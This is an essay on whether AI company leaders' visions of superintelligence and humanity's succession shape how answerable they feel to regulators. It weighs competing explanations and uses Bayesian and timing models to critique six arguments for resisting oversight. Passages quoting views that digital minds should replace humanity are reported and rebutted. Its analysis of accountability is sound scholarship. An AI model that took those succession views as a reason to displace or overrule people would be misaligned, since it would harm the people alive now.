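# Whether AI leaders' visions of the future explain their attitudes to public accountability

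## The claim and the explanations that compete with it

The leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. After that they expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in almost every field. Some promise that these machines will solve humanity's problems, some warn that they may end humanity, and many do both. The same leaders decide what to tell regulators, whom to let inspect their systems and which laws to back or fight. Some critics think these leaders feel little duty to answer to the public because of where they believe history is going. Others think such talk about the future is a way of selling, or that anyone who ran such a company would end up talking this way.

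In *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, published in TIME, the scholar of religion Liz Bucar (2026) writes, "Your eschatology shapes your ethics," and uses this idea to explain why some AI leaders seem uninterested in being accountable. Everyone, she writes, carries some picture of the world at its best or worst. Scholars of religion call this an eschatology, from the Greek for "last things". It is a set of beliefs about where things are heading and what that implies for the present, and a person doesn't need a religion to have one. Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, thinks people build the good future with free childcare and buses. Stephen Miller, an architect of the American immigration crackdown, thinks the country had it, lost it and can get it back by mass deportation. In describing the future, each of them also tells people what they must do now.

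Others had already noticed that talk about AI sounds religious. Christian teaching usually counts four last things (death, judgement, heaven and hell). In *Conjuring the End*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz (2025) uses the word "techno-eschatology" for technological visions that carry over ideas of judgement, salvation and transcendence. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, religious and secular prophecies share a sequence in which a crisis gives way to a perfected world, whether a heavenly kingdom or a society without scarcity. The likeness is real, but critics sometimes infer too much from it, since a forecast that resembles an apocalyptic prophecy can still be accurate, and people can use such a forecast to sell something without believing it.

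An eschatology can also be a prediction, a wish, or both. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* separates the descriptive belief that digital minds will replace humanity from the normative belief that they should. The computer scientist Richard Sutton holds both. He calls succession to AI inevitable and urges people to "embrace and prepare for it". Many people in the industry hold only the first belief and dread the outcome. Bucar reasons from belief to obligation, so it matters a good deal which of these beliefs a leader holds.

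Nathalie Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, treats the beliefs as sincere, and as dangerous for that reason. She works on technology policy, and until 2025 she thought such ideas were too far from reality to be worth arguing about. She changed her mind because the people who hold them now have power and, in her view, use it to dismantle the institutions that keep everyone else safe. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), argues instead that the industry has imposed the extinction story on public debate, by playing on a long tradition of tales about thinking machines and by cultivating a myth of very clever men whose inventions nobody else can understand.

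Maréchal's and Ball's explanations are more alike than they seem. Maréchal also calls the promise of AGI "typical Silicon Valley speculative hype" and notes that SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, used it in its 2026 pitch to investors. Ball suspects that the clever men have come to believe the myth of their own genius. Maréchal and Ball differ over whether the belief or its usefulness came first.

### What it means to be accountable

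In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complains that "accountability" has become a dustbin for good intentions. Writing about the European Union, he narrows the word to a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a single journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from criminal penalties to a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose any consequences, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

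A fair amount of what AI companies do in the name of openness fails this test. A company that posts a safety report on its website is being transparent, but Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, since nobody in particular has to examine the report and question its writers. A chief executive who publishes an essay urging governments to slow AI down has contributed to policy, which Bovens would class as participation, because accountability mostly concerns what the actor has already done. An outside test that a company commissions voluntarily could qualify, because Bovens lets the obligation be informal or even self-imposed, provided that the tester can pass judgement and that the judgement may have consequences.

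Bucar's claim is about what leaders think, rather than the arrangement between people described above. Psychologists use a separate term, felt accountability, for a person's own sense of whom they must answer to, whatever the law requires. *Understanding Felt Accountability* (Schillemans, Overman and colleagues, 2021) divides this state of mind into three parts: the person expects to have to explain a decision, regards the forum as legitimate, and believes it has enough expertise to judge.

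The parts can vary independently, and for AI leaders they plausibly do. A chief executive may be certain that a Senate committee will summon him and that no senator on it understands the technology. Schillemans and colleagues suggest that people who expect scrutiny but do not respect it could turn to gaming, lying and obstruction. They had in mind the heads of public agencies, who have a ministry above them. The head of a private AI company does not, so the parts about legitimacy and expertise may well matter even more.

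The claim that AI leaders do not care about accountability conflates feeling answerable, supporting regulation, and submitting to it, which means letting a forum with real powers question and judge one's conduct. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* draws a related distinction between accountability as a virtue, a quality for which we praise officials, and accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that can hold them to account whether or not they have the virtue.

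A leader can have any one of the three without the others. A company may fight a bill, lose, and then fully obey the law. A leader may also support rules but feel answerable to nobody outside a small circle. David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thinks this second case is the normal one. He is writing about the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking that overlaps heavily with the field of AI safety. He says its members believe they are more gifted than everyone else, and so want the industry to regulate itself or, failing that, want its wisest leaders to reach agreements that governments then adopt and enforce. Someone with this attitude could call for regulation often and still think no forum is fit to judge him. Karpf is hostile to the Rationalists and offers no survey of what they think, but the attitude he describes is coherent, and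 anyone who counted public endorsements of regulation would miss it.

### Conviction, strategy, position and self-persuasion

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the leading companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed more cautiously.

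According to the conviction explanation, AI leaders mean what they say, and their beliefs shape whom they feel answerable to. In a resignation post that Rebecca Solnit (2026) quotes at length in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, Coxon insists that the warnings are not a marketing stunt and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (quoted in Nils Gilman, 2026, *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*). Both are well placed to know what their colleagues think, and their testimony supports sincerity about the danger, but it is not evidence about whether the fear makes anyone feel less answerable to a regulator. If it does, we should expect two things that no rival explanation predicts: two leaders with the same commercial interests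 but different visions should treat regulators differently, and a leader whose vision changes should change behaviour even if their commercial interests stay the same.

Under the strategy explanation, leaders choose the vision they voice because it serves their interests. Cory Doctorow (2026) gives the most detailed version in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*. He argues that customers can switch chatbots so easily that any company that stops spending on better models will lose them to a competitor. The companies would love to agree to stop, but antitrust law forbids such a pact, and it would also leave the market to Chinese models, which Doctorow puts about four months behind. Public fear of superintelligence could persuade the government to let the companies stop competing and to protect them from China. Schwarz focuses on investors, arguing that persuading people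 a technology is close to divine raises the value of the company that promises to deliver it, so the story is "ultimately, about money".

Natasha Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk (the danger of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) is a convenient way to avoid addressing the harms that AI already does. She adds that this talk became prominent just as opposition to data centres was spreading. This may be enough for a political argument, but it is incomplete as an explanation, because many sincere beliefs are also convenient. Showing that the talk is strategic would require evidence that leaders tell each audience whatever works best with that audience, and private records showing that they do not believe what they say in public.

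Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that all the explanations based on strategy are plainly false. He argues that researchers with no stake in the companies worry as much as the executives do, and that the executives were worried before they had companies. He cites the record of a long debate on AI risk that Amodei took part in during October 2013, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in technology. This is good evidence against the idea that Amodei invented the fear to sell a product, but much weaker evidence against the idea that his fear is old and honest and he now chooses when to voice it, how loudly, and which laws to link it to.

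The position explanation holds that any firm at the front of AI development would come to speak and act this way, whoever led it, even if its leaders neither believed in their visions nor used them strategically. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher whom Gilman cites, says that alarm is greatest among those who work most closely with the technology, and that competition keeps them building it anyway. Doctorow's account of companies that must run to stay in place fits both the position and strategy explanations, which are hard to tell apart until a leader leaves. If position is what counts, a board could replace a visionary founder with an accountant without changing how the company treats regulators, and a founder whose firm fell far behind would soon stop speaking and acting this way.

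Another explanation is self-persuasion, which means coming to believe a claim because one has reason to convince others of it. Psychologists and economists have studied it in experiments. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, applies a version of it to Amodei and to himself in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026). He argues that people feel pain when they fail to meet their own standards or their group's, and that they cope by building a self-image full of flattering lies. They then explain their actions with whatever reasons fit that image. A leader who had persuaded himself in this way would pass any test of sincerity, since he would say the same thing in his diary as in public. Only the timing would reveal it, because the belief would appear after the interest it serves and change when that interest changes.

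Amodei feared superintelligence before he had a company. But Karpf is describing a different belief when he says that each of the leading men has convinced himself that the fate of humanity depends on his own company building it first. No one can believe this before he has a company, so it is far more plausible as a product of self-persuasion than Amodei's earlier fear is.

These explanations can all be true at once, and the more careful writers combine them. Karpf thinks the leaders believe what they say about superintelligence but will also say whatever suits them at the moment. Goertzel finds sincere worry thoroughly mixed with self-interest. The same person might fear extinction (conviction), speak of it most when a helpful bill is before Congress (strategy) and keep building because a rival would otherwise take the lead (position). It is therefore more useful to ask how much each contributes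 to a particular act, and some kinds of evidence are far more useful than others for judging that.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief given new evidence, makes the difference easy to see. To apply it, we compare how likely we would be to see this evidence if the leader were sincere with how likely we would be to see it if he were not. The numbers that follow are invented to show the arithmetic.

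Imagine 100 sincere leaders and 100 strategic ones, and a reader who has no idea which kind he is listening to. Suppose that 80 of the sincere leaders would warn in public that AI could cause human extinction. Suppose that 60 of the strategic ones would do so too, because the warning also advertises a powerful product. The reader now hears a warning. It comes from one of 140 people, of whom 80 are sincere, so the chance of sincerity is 80/140, or 57%. In symbols:

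P(sincere | warning) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

The reader began at 50% and has learned very little. Now suppose the leader turns down a valuable contract on principle, and that 30 of the sincere leaders would do this but only 5 of the strategic ones. Of the 35 who refuse, 30 are sincere, so the reader moves from 50% to 86%. Most sincere leaders would have taken the contract, but the refusal is still informative because strategic leaders would so seldom copy it. The ratio of the two rates is 6 to 1, compared with 4 to 3 for the warning. The refusal is a costly act, meaning one that loses money, power or allies and that a purely strategic actor would be unlikely to choose.

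Accepting the contract is much weaker evidence about a leader's sincerity than refusing it. Seventy sincere leaders and 95 strategic ones would accept, so acceptance lowers the chance that a leader is sincere only to 42%. Critics who treat each lucrative deal as proof of insincerity overstate what it shows.

Much of the disagreement between Alexander and the people he criticises is about one of these invented figures, the 60 strategic leaders in 100 who would warn of extinction. Karpf cites the columnist Matt Levine's observation that a technology powerful enough to end the world makes a very good sales pitch. If that is right, strategic leaders might warn as often as sincere ones, say 80 times in 100, and a warning would be no evidence of whether a leader is sincere. Alexander thinks such a corporate plot would be incredibly dumb. If he is right and only 20 strategic leaders in 100 would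 try it, a single warning raises the chance that a leader is sincere to 80%. Neither writer has measured the rate.

More warnings from the same leader don't help much either, because whatever led the leader to issue the first, whether fear or a communications plan, would also lead to the others. A reader who treated ten such warnings as independent evidence would wrongly raise their confidence from 50% to about 95%.

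The starting estimate also matters. A cynic who gives sincerity only a 20% chance will raise that to 25% on hearing the warning and to 60% on seeing the refusal, so two fair-minded people can see the same act and still disagree. Their disagreement concerns only the first half of Bucar's claim. A leader's refusal of the contract is good evidence that he believes in his vision, but whether that belief makes him feel answerable to fewer people or to more depends on what the vision contains and how he reasons from it.

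## How a belief about the future could change whom a developer answers to

Nobody can read a duty straight off a forecast. A leader who expects superintelligence, and feels answerable to fewer people because of it, has got from one to the other by some argument, even if he has never written it down. At least six such arguments are in circulation:

1. From succession: AI will replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. A developer answers in the end to whoever inherits the future. So the people alive today are not its final constituency.
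2. From lives saved: superintelligence will cure disease and perhaps ageing. Outside control would delay it. So outside control kills people, and a developer may resist it.
3. From the careful builder: superintelligence could destroy humanity, and somebody will build it. A careful developer is less likely to cause a disaster than a careless one. So the careful developer must get there first and refuse any control that slows it down.
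4. From the rival state: the country that builds superintelligence first will dominate the rest. A hostile state must not be that country. So a developer answers to its own government and not to the public.
5. From inevitability: AI is coming whatever anyone does. Nobody has to answer for what they could not have prevented. So developers have nothing to answer for.
6. From lack of time: superintelligence will arrive within a few years. Legislatures take longer than that to act. So developers must decide for themselves.

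Most of these premises, if true, would show that a developer should hurry, win or carry on regardless, but not that it should be exempt from accountability for what it does. A surgeon can be right to operate at once and still owe the hospital an explanation afterwards. Some forms of accountability do cause delay, such as a licence that a company must obtain before it releases a model. An inquiry after an accident causes almost no delay, so an argument for haste is not a reason to resist one.

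### Expecting successors and welcoming them

The argument from succession depends on whether a leader only expects digital minds to replace humanity or also wants them to. The philosopher Émile Torres, who drew that distinction in the Truthdig essay, thinks nearly everyone in Silicon Valley expects replacement and a growing number want it, though the evidence consists of quotations rather than a count. Musk has called humanity a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence (a bootloader is the small program that runs first and loads a computer's operating system), yet he hopes biological minds will survive as a backstop. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, has called digital life "natural and desirable".

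Expecting AI to replace humanity gives a developer no reason to ignore the people alive now, and may give him more to explain to them, since he is helping to build what he thinks will displace them. Wanting that replacement matters more, because it changes what he counts as success. Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI research firm, thinks the great moral aim of AGI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so valuable that one would gladly let it control the government. Someone who believes this will think a regulator who tries to prevent humanity's replacement is pursuing the wrong goal.

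Even then, the conclusion follows only if the machine being built is a worthy successor and its worth entitles the developer to overrule people who never agreed to make way for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, illustrates why the first condition matters. Torres quotes him saying that he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. Yet he and his co-author Nate Soares want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, because they regard the machines that companies would build as almost certain doom.

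Machines that do not exist cannot ask questions or punish anyone. A developer who says he answers to humanity's successors is, for now, answering to his own idea of them, whereas Bovens's definition of accountability requires him to answer to someone else.

### What a year's delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. If superintelligence would either kill everyone or end death for everyone still living when it arrives, and we count only people alive today, a year's delay means that about 0.75% of them die before it could save them. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 1% of them. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

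In symbols, let d be the share of people who die during the year, p the risk of extinction from launching now, and c the cut in that risk from waiting. Waiting saves more people if

(1 − d)(1 − p + c) > 1 − p, or c > (1 − p) × d / (1 − d)

With d at 0.75%, a year of safety work is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 0.75 percentage points when the risk is small, or 0.6 points when the risk is 20%. The required cut shrinks as the risk grows because some of the people an early launch would have saved from old age would die in the launch instead. A year that took the risk from 10% to 9% would therefore be worthwhile, but a year that took it from 2% to 1.5% would not.

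"Delay kills" is therefore true on these assumptions, but it doesn't settle whether to delay. Anyone who uses it to argue against regulation also has to show that the delay would do little to improve safety.

The answer changes greatly if people who do not yet exist also count. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated that every second's delay in settling the nearby galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and ten million years is only 1% of a billion. If only people now alive count, the same cut justifies a delay of about sixteen months. A leader who cites the trillions yet to be born as a reason to rush is therefore mistaken, because counting them justifies a much longer delay to reduce the risk.

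Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who care only about those already living would have to weigh speed against safety, and he does so in his 2026 paper. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it succeeds and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching at once raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the risk of killing everyone. This holds for any risk below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how many years success would add, and would be 33% if success added only 20 years to the average life.

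When waiting makes AI safer, the best plan is often a short delay. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people facing a 5% risk should launch at once, those facing 20% should wait eight months, and those facing 50% should wait about nine years.

These delays come out short partly because of a simplification. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, more than three times the share of people who actually die, since real deaths fall mostly in old age. His formula amounts to a rule for when to stop waiting: launch once the risk has fallen to

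(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. With his figures the rule gives 18.6%, and a 20% risk falls to that level in eight months. With a death rate of 0.75% the rule gives 6%, which takes about eleven years to reach. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a rising rate as they age, but the increase from eight months is still far larger than the delay from a few months' argument with a regulator.

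Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that they should move quickly to the point where they could launch AGI, then perhaps pause briefly, since they can learn most about safety once they have the real system to test. One way to arrange a pause that he finds relatively attractive is for a leading company to give up some of its lead voluntarily, partly because this needs no regulator. A chief executive could follow this advice conscientiously without submitting to anyone's judgement.

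In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences and gives the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that one can work out the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. So the most careful version of the argument from lives saved leaves open whom a developer must answer to.

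### Getting there before a careless company or a hostile state

The argument from the careful builder has twice persuaded people to found a new AI developer, which added a competitor to the race each time. According to the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, OpenAI's founders did not trust commercial interests to get AGI right, so they set the organisation up as a nonprofit. Some of its key people later left to found Anthropic, which was supposed to take the risks more seriously.

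The case for a careful company joining the race depends on how its competitors would react, as well as on whether it really is careful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if one of the existing companies wins and 10% if the newcomer does. If the newcomer has a 50% chance of winning, its entry lowers the overall risk to 15%. But if its entry also makes everyone hurry, and this adds six percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk rises to 21% and the world would have been safer without it. Careless companies also think they are careful, and an outside forum that could inspect them all would be better placed to compare them than any of their founders.

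Even a developer who is right on both counts has reason to resist only the controls that bind it but not its rivals. Controls that bind everyone would also slow careless developers, so a developer that truly fears human extinction should want them, unless it thinks nobody could enforce them.

Fear of a rival state makes enforcement look harder and has also shaped what lawmakers think they may ask for. Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. The head of one AI company warned the senators against China's state-driven model of regulation, and a senator worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. In Leach's reading, this talk of American values closed off criticism of American companies. Farrell, drawing on off-the-record conversations, reports that prominent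 people in the Biden administration expected AI to be able to improve itself before long, and that they denied China the most advanced chips mainly for that reason. If he is right, people in government as well as in the companies had come to believe in this vision.

But a developer who answers to its government is still accountable. In a democracy, it answers to the legislature and the courts, and through them to the public. Anyone who wants to leave the public out must also argue that public scrutiny would help the rival more than it would improve the developer's conduct. That might justify secrecy about technical details, but not about everything. The United States built up its nuclear arsenal in fear of a rival, but a joint committee of Congress oversaw the programme from 1946.

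The government also has to be willing to judge developers. Farrell describes the Trump administration's approach as a shifting convergence between ideas of American greatness and the interests of well-connected companies. Officials who need a company to win are poorly placed to punish it. Bostrom sees a related danger in a pause on AI development that exempts national security. Such a pause could push AI work into the military, which would reduce transparency and democratic oversight and increase the risk of a coup.

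### If AI is inevitable, or only very soon

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "discursive insulation" for shielding AI's makers from accountability by describing AI as inevitable, too complex to govern or beyond human control. The researchers marked 27 passages on this theme in 15 academic papers, but only four in their interviews with 27 AI professionals. They suggest that practitioners may not recognise the strategy or may take it for granted. Another possibility is that scholars write about it more than practitioners use it. The interviewees were mostly people such as engineers, lawyers and researchers, so the figures are weak evidence about chief executives.

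Inevitability is a weak argument against holding developers accountable. Courts try murderers even though their victims would have died eventually. Even if somebody will build superintelligence, that doesn't settle who builds it, when, or with what precautions, and a developer can answer for all of those. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an act even if he could not have done otherwise, so long as the lack of alternatives was not why he did it. By this reasoning, a developer who wanted to build AI anyway can't use the fact that others would have built it as an excuse.

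The forecast is also less certain than it sounds. Torres illustrates Silicon Valley's determinism with Bostrom's conjecture that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. But the conjecture assumes that "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", and a campaigner for a ban wants to decide whether they cease. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp complain that determinism turns a guess about AGI into a fixed constraint on policy, when AGI should be treated as one of the outcomes that policy may promote or avoid. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the same habit in essays that present AGI as the next in a series of historical ages.

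The belief can still have effects. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings that Leach studied, rejected calls for a pause in AI development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen". He was predicting what Congress and the companies would do, and he had some power over it.

Leach also notices a contradiction in how the industry's witnesses described AI, as both unstoppable and so fragile that anything beyond light regulation would stall it. The arguments from inevitability and from lives saved conflict in the same way, because if nobody can delay AI, a regulator cannot cause millions of deaths by delaying it. The two are consistent if AI is inevitable in the world but not in any one country, so that strict rules would only move it abroad, but the case against regulation then depends on the argument from the rival state.

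Determinism also does not settle what anyone should do about regulation. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds it in both the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the investor Marc Andreessen. The institute, which is Yudkowsky's organisation, expects doom and wants international controls, while Andreessen expects progress and wants free markets.

The argument from lack of time is better, because oversight can fall behind. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law did not enter into force until August 2024. Nguyen and colleagues say one cause of unaccountability is that AI's speed, scale or complexity can exceed what human overseers can handle. But legislatures can choose to move fast, and sometimes do when they are frightened. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, a sweeping security law, within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, although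 that law is not a good argument for haste. Courts and existing regulators can also question a company without waiting for a new statute.

A leader who believes time is short could conclude either that he must act without permission or that he must help lawmakers act now. To reach the first conclusion, he has to assume that lawmakers will fail even with his help.

### Popper's objection and the case for outside checks

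The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that a vision of the future can make its holders unwilling to listen. He contrasted utopian reformers, who first settle on an ideal society and then judge every measure by whether it brings that society closer, with piecemeal reformers, who try to remedy the worst present evils one at a time and expect to make mistakes.

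Popper's objection to utopian politics was partly about knowledge. Rebuilding a whole society takes a long time and hurts many people, so the reformer hears constant complaints and learns to ignore them. Some are reasonable, and by ignoring those he loses his means of finding out that he has gone wrong. With so much changing at once, he also can't tell which measure caused which result. And since no scientific method can choose between ultimate ideals, people who disagree about them tend to resort to force. In a later essay Popper added a moral objection, that no generation should be sacrificed for the sake of later ones.

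This is perhaps the best account of how the mechanism Bucar describes would work. A leader who is sure of the future they are working toward will treat a regulator's question as just another complaint. But the account fits only some AI leaders. Popper had in mind planners with the power of a state and a blueprint for society, whereas most companies promise a technology and are vague about the society it would lead to. Leaders who mainly want to prevent extinction are fighting a definite evil, as Popper recommended. His remedy of trial and error also has a limit here, because it works only if people survive their errors.

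The case for outside checks starts from the limits of holding developers to account after the fact. An inquiry after a plane crash makes later flights safer, but nobody could hold an inquiry into human extinction. If the worst outcome is irreversible, outsiders have to question and judge a developer before it launches a system. A check that might prevent the loss also becomes more valuable as the possible loss grows.

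If advanced AI could prevent the deaths that occur while it is delayed, a three-month outside review would mean about 15 million lives lost. The review would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points. If future generations are counted as in Bostrom's 2003 paper, a cut of one forty-millionth of a percentage point would be enough.

Developers also have their own interests in the gamble. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Bostrom grants that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable do, and that the people who launch it successfully might gain outsized profits and glory. So even a developer who knew the exact odds would not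 know which launch date was right for everyone else.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström concludes that a bet this large needs informed consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. No existing institution could collect it, and elected governments are the nearest substitute.

Müller and Spielkamp distrust this style of reasoning because, they point out, multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by countless future people makes the rights of anyone alive today negligible in comparison. They are right about the danger, but the reasoning does not favour companies in particular. It would justify a government seizing an AI company as easily as a company ignoring the government.

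All of these calculations depend on the assumption that outside control makes AI safer. Bostrom lists many ways it might not. Poorly designed rules could produce paperwork instead of safety, or drive the work to less scrupulous developers, and a pause could require controls that stay in place after they are no longer needed. High stakes are therefore a reason for a leader to keep regulators out if he expects results like these, but to let them in if he thinks they are competent.

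## Surveys and experiments on belief and felt accountability

Researchers have tested parts of the argument on people who are easier to study than AI chief executives, including American churchgoers, advertising staff, the heads of ordinary companies and competitive debaters. They cannot randomly assign visions of the future to AI chief executives and then observe how those executives treat regulators.

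### Expecting the end and wanting to prevent it

Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, asked whether beliefs about the end of the world change what people want from their government. They reasoned that Americans who expect Christ to return think humanity has less time left, and so see less point in paying to protect later generations from climate change. In the national election survey they used, 56% of respondents believed that Jesus will return to Earth someday. According to HuffPost's *Climate Change Study*, these believers were 12 percentage points less likely than others to agree strongly that the government should act on global warming, and 10 points more likely to disagree, after controlling for ideology, demographics, belief in biblical authority and climate scepticism. Nature World News (2013) reports an effect of almost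 20% without controls for party, ideology and distrust of the media, so politics explains a good part of the raw difference.

The survey's wording makes even the smaller figure hard to interpret. Respondents rated a single statement that global warming is a problem, that it requires immediate government action, and that the purpose of this action is to prevent devastation and catastrophic loss of life. A researcher who spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians points out in Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* that a person could object to any part of this statement. Many of the interviewees distrusted the government on every subject. People in all nine focus groups thought scientists were predicting an apocalypse, and they rejected the idea because they believed only the Bible could foretell how the world ends.

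The question about belief was also too broad. As Joe Carter notes in Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*, the Nicene Creed has included Christ's return since 381, so the survey counted almost every orthodox Christian as an end-times believer. The interviewer in Religion Dispatches found climate apathy only among people who were passionate about the end times. Those who expected Christ at some unknown date had bank accounts and sent their children to college, and they nearly always described caring for the Earth as a duty. If that is typical, expecting the end changes what people do mainly when they think it is close, as many AI leaders do.

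The Pew Research Center (2022) asked the better question of whether humanity is living in the end times now. Pew called the link between this belief and concern about the climate "modest", in a statement that Charisma News quotes. Of those who thought the end times had come, 51% considered climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62% of those who did not. Political party mattered more than religion. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* (Saunders, Pomati and Pidgeon, 2026) describes the evidence on eschatology and climate attitudes as mixed. It cites a study of young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a chance of renewal and generally cared about the environment.

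None of this shows that the belief causes the attitude, but an experiment described in *Belief in Divine (Versus Human) Control of Earth Affects Perceived Threat* (2024) comes closer. The researchers randomly assigned 3,333 American adults to read one of two invented articles or no article. The first article reported a consensus among religious scholars that God, not humanity, controls the Earth's future, and the second reported the reverse. Readers of the first were less likely than readers of the second to call climate change a major problem, to want policies against it, or to request information about it from a federal agency. *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern* reports that the article about human control had the stronger effect.

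The result is most relevant to the argument from inevitability. A chief executive who tells the public that nobody can stop AI is sending a message similar to the article about God. If it works in the same way, it would reduce public demand for regulation whether or not the chief executive believed it. But the experiment tested the people who received the message, so it offers no evidence about how repeating such a message affects the speaker.

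Few AI leaders expect God to end the world, so a study that also covers secular endings is more useful here. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) measured five aspects of such beliefs: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine force will, how much influence one has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 American adults who were Christian, Jewish, Muslim or not religious. Each participant considered one of five kinds of global risk, such as environmental disaster or technological dangers including AI. They rated its severity, how much of it they would tolerate, and their support for extreme measures against it.

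People who thought the end of the world was near saw the risks as more severe and supported more extreme measures, while those who thought a divine force would cause it supported fewer such measures. One result puzzled the researchers, according to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026). People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk, but they too were more willing to take extreme action against it. This was still true after the researchers controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

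It looks less puzzling in an AI leader. Someone who expects superintelligence soon, thinks people will build it, believes he can influence how it turns out and hopes for a utopia afterwards would score high on four of the five aspects. Billet said in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people who believe in their own role and a utopia to follow can tolerate threats that distress others. Of everything in this research, that comes closest to describing a person who calls a technology potentially fatal and keeps building it.

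Even so, the survey did not measure accountability. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that the survey's extreme measures included spending 10% of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government. The survey treats someone who wants Congress to spend the money and someone who wants to overthrow the government as both supporting extreme action, although the first is relying on an accountable institution and the second has given up on it.

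StudyFinds also reports that beliefs about the end accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were. That is a lot for one set of attitudes, but knowing a person's beliefs about the end reduces the typical error in guessing how severe they consider a risk by only about 8%, since √(1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.92. The link may be stronger in people who have thought about the end of the world for twenty years, but we can't assume that. The study was also observational, so some other trait could produce both the beliefs and the views of risk.

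### When having to answer changes a decision

Whether leaders feel answerable matters only if the feeling affects what they decide. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people expected to have to justify their judgements to an audience. This expectation made people think harder and more self-critically only if they learned of it before forming an opinion and did not know the audience's views. The audience also had to be well informed, care about accuracy, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

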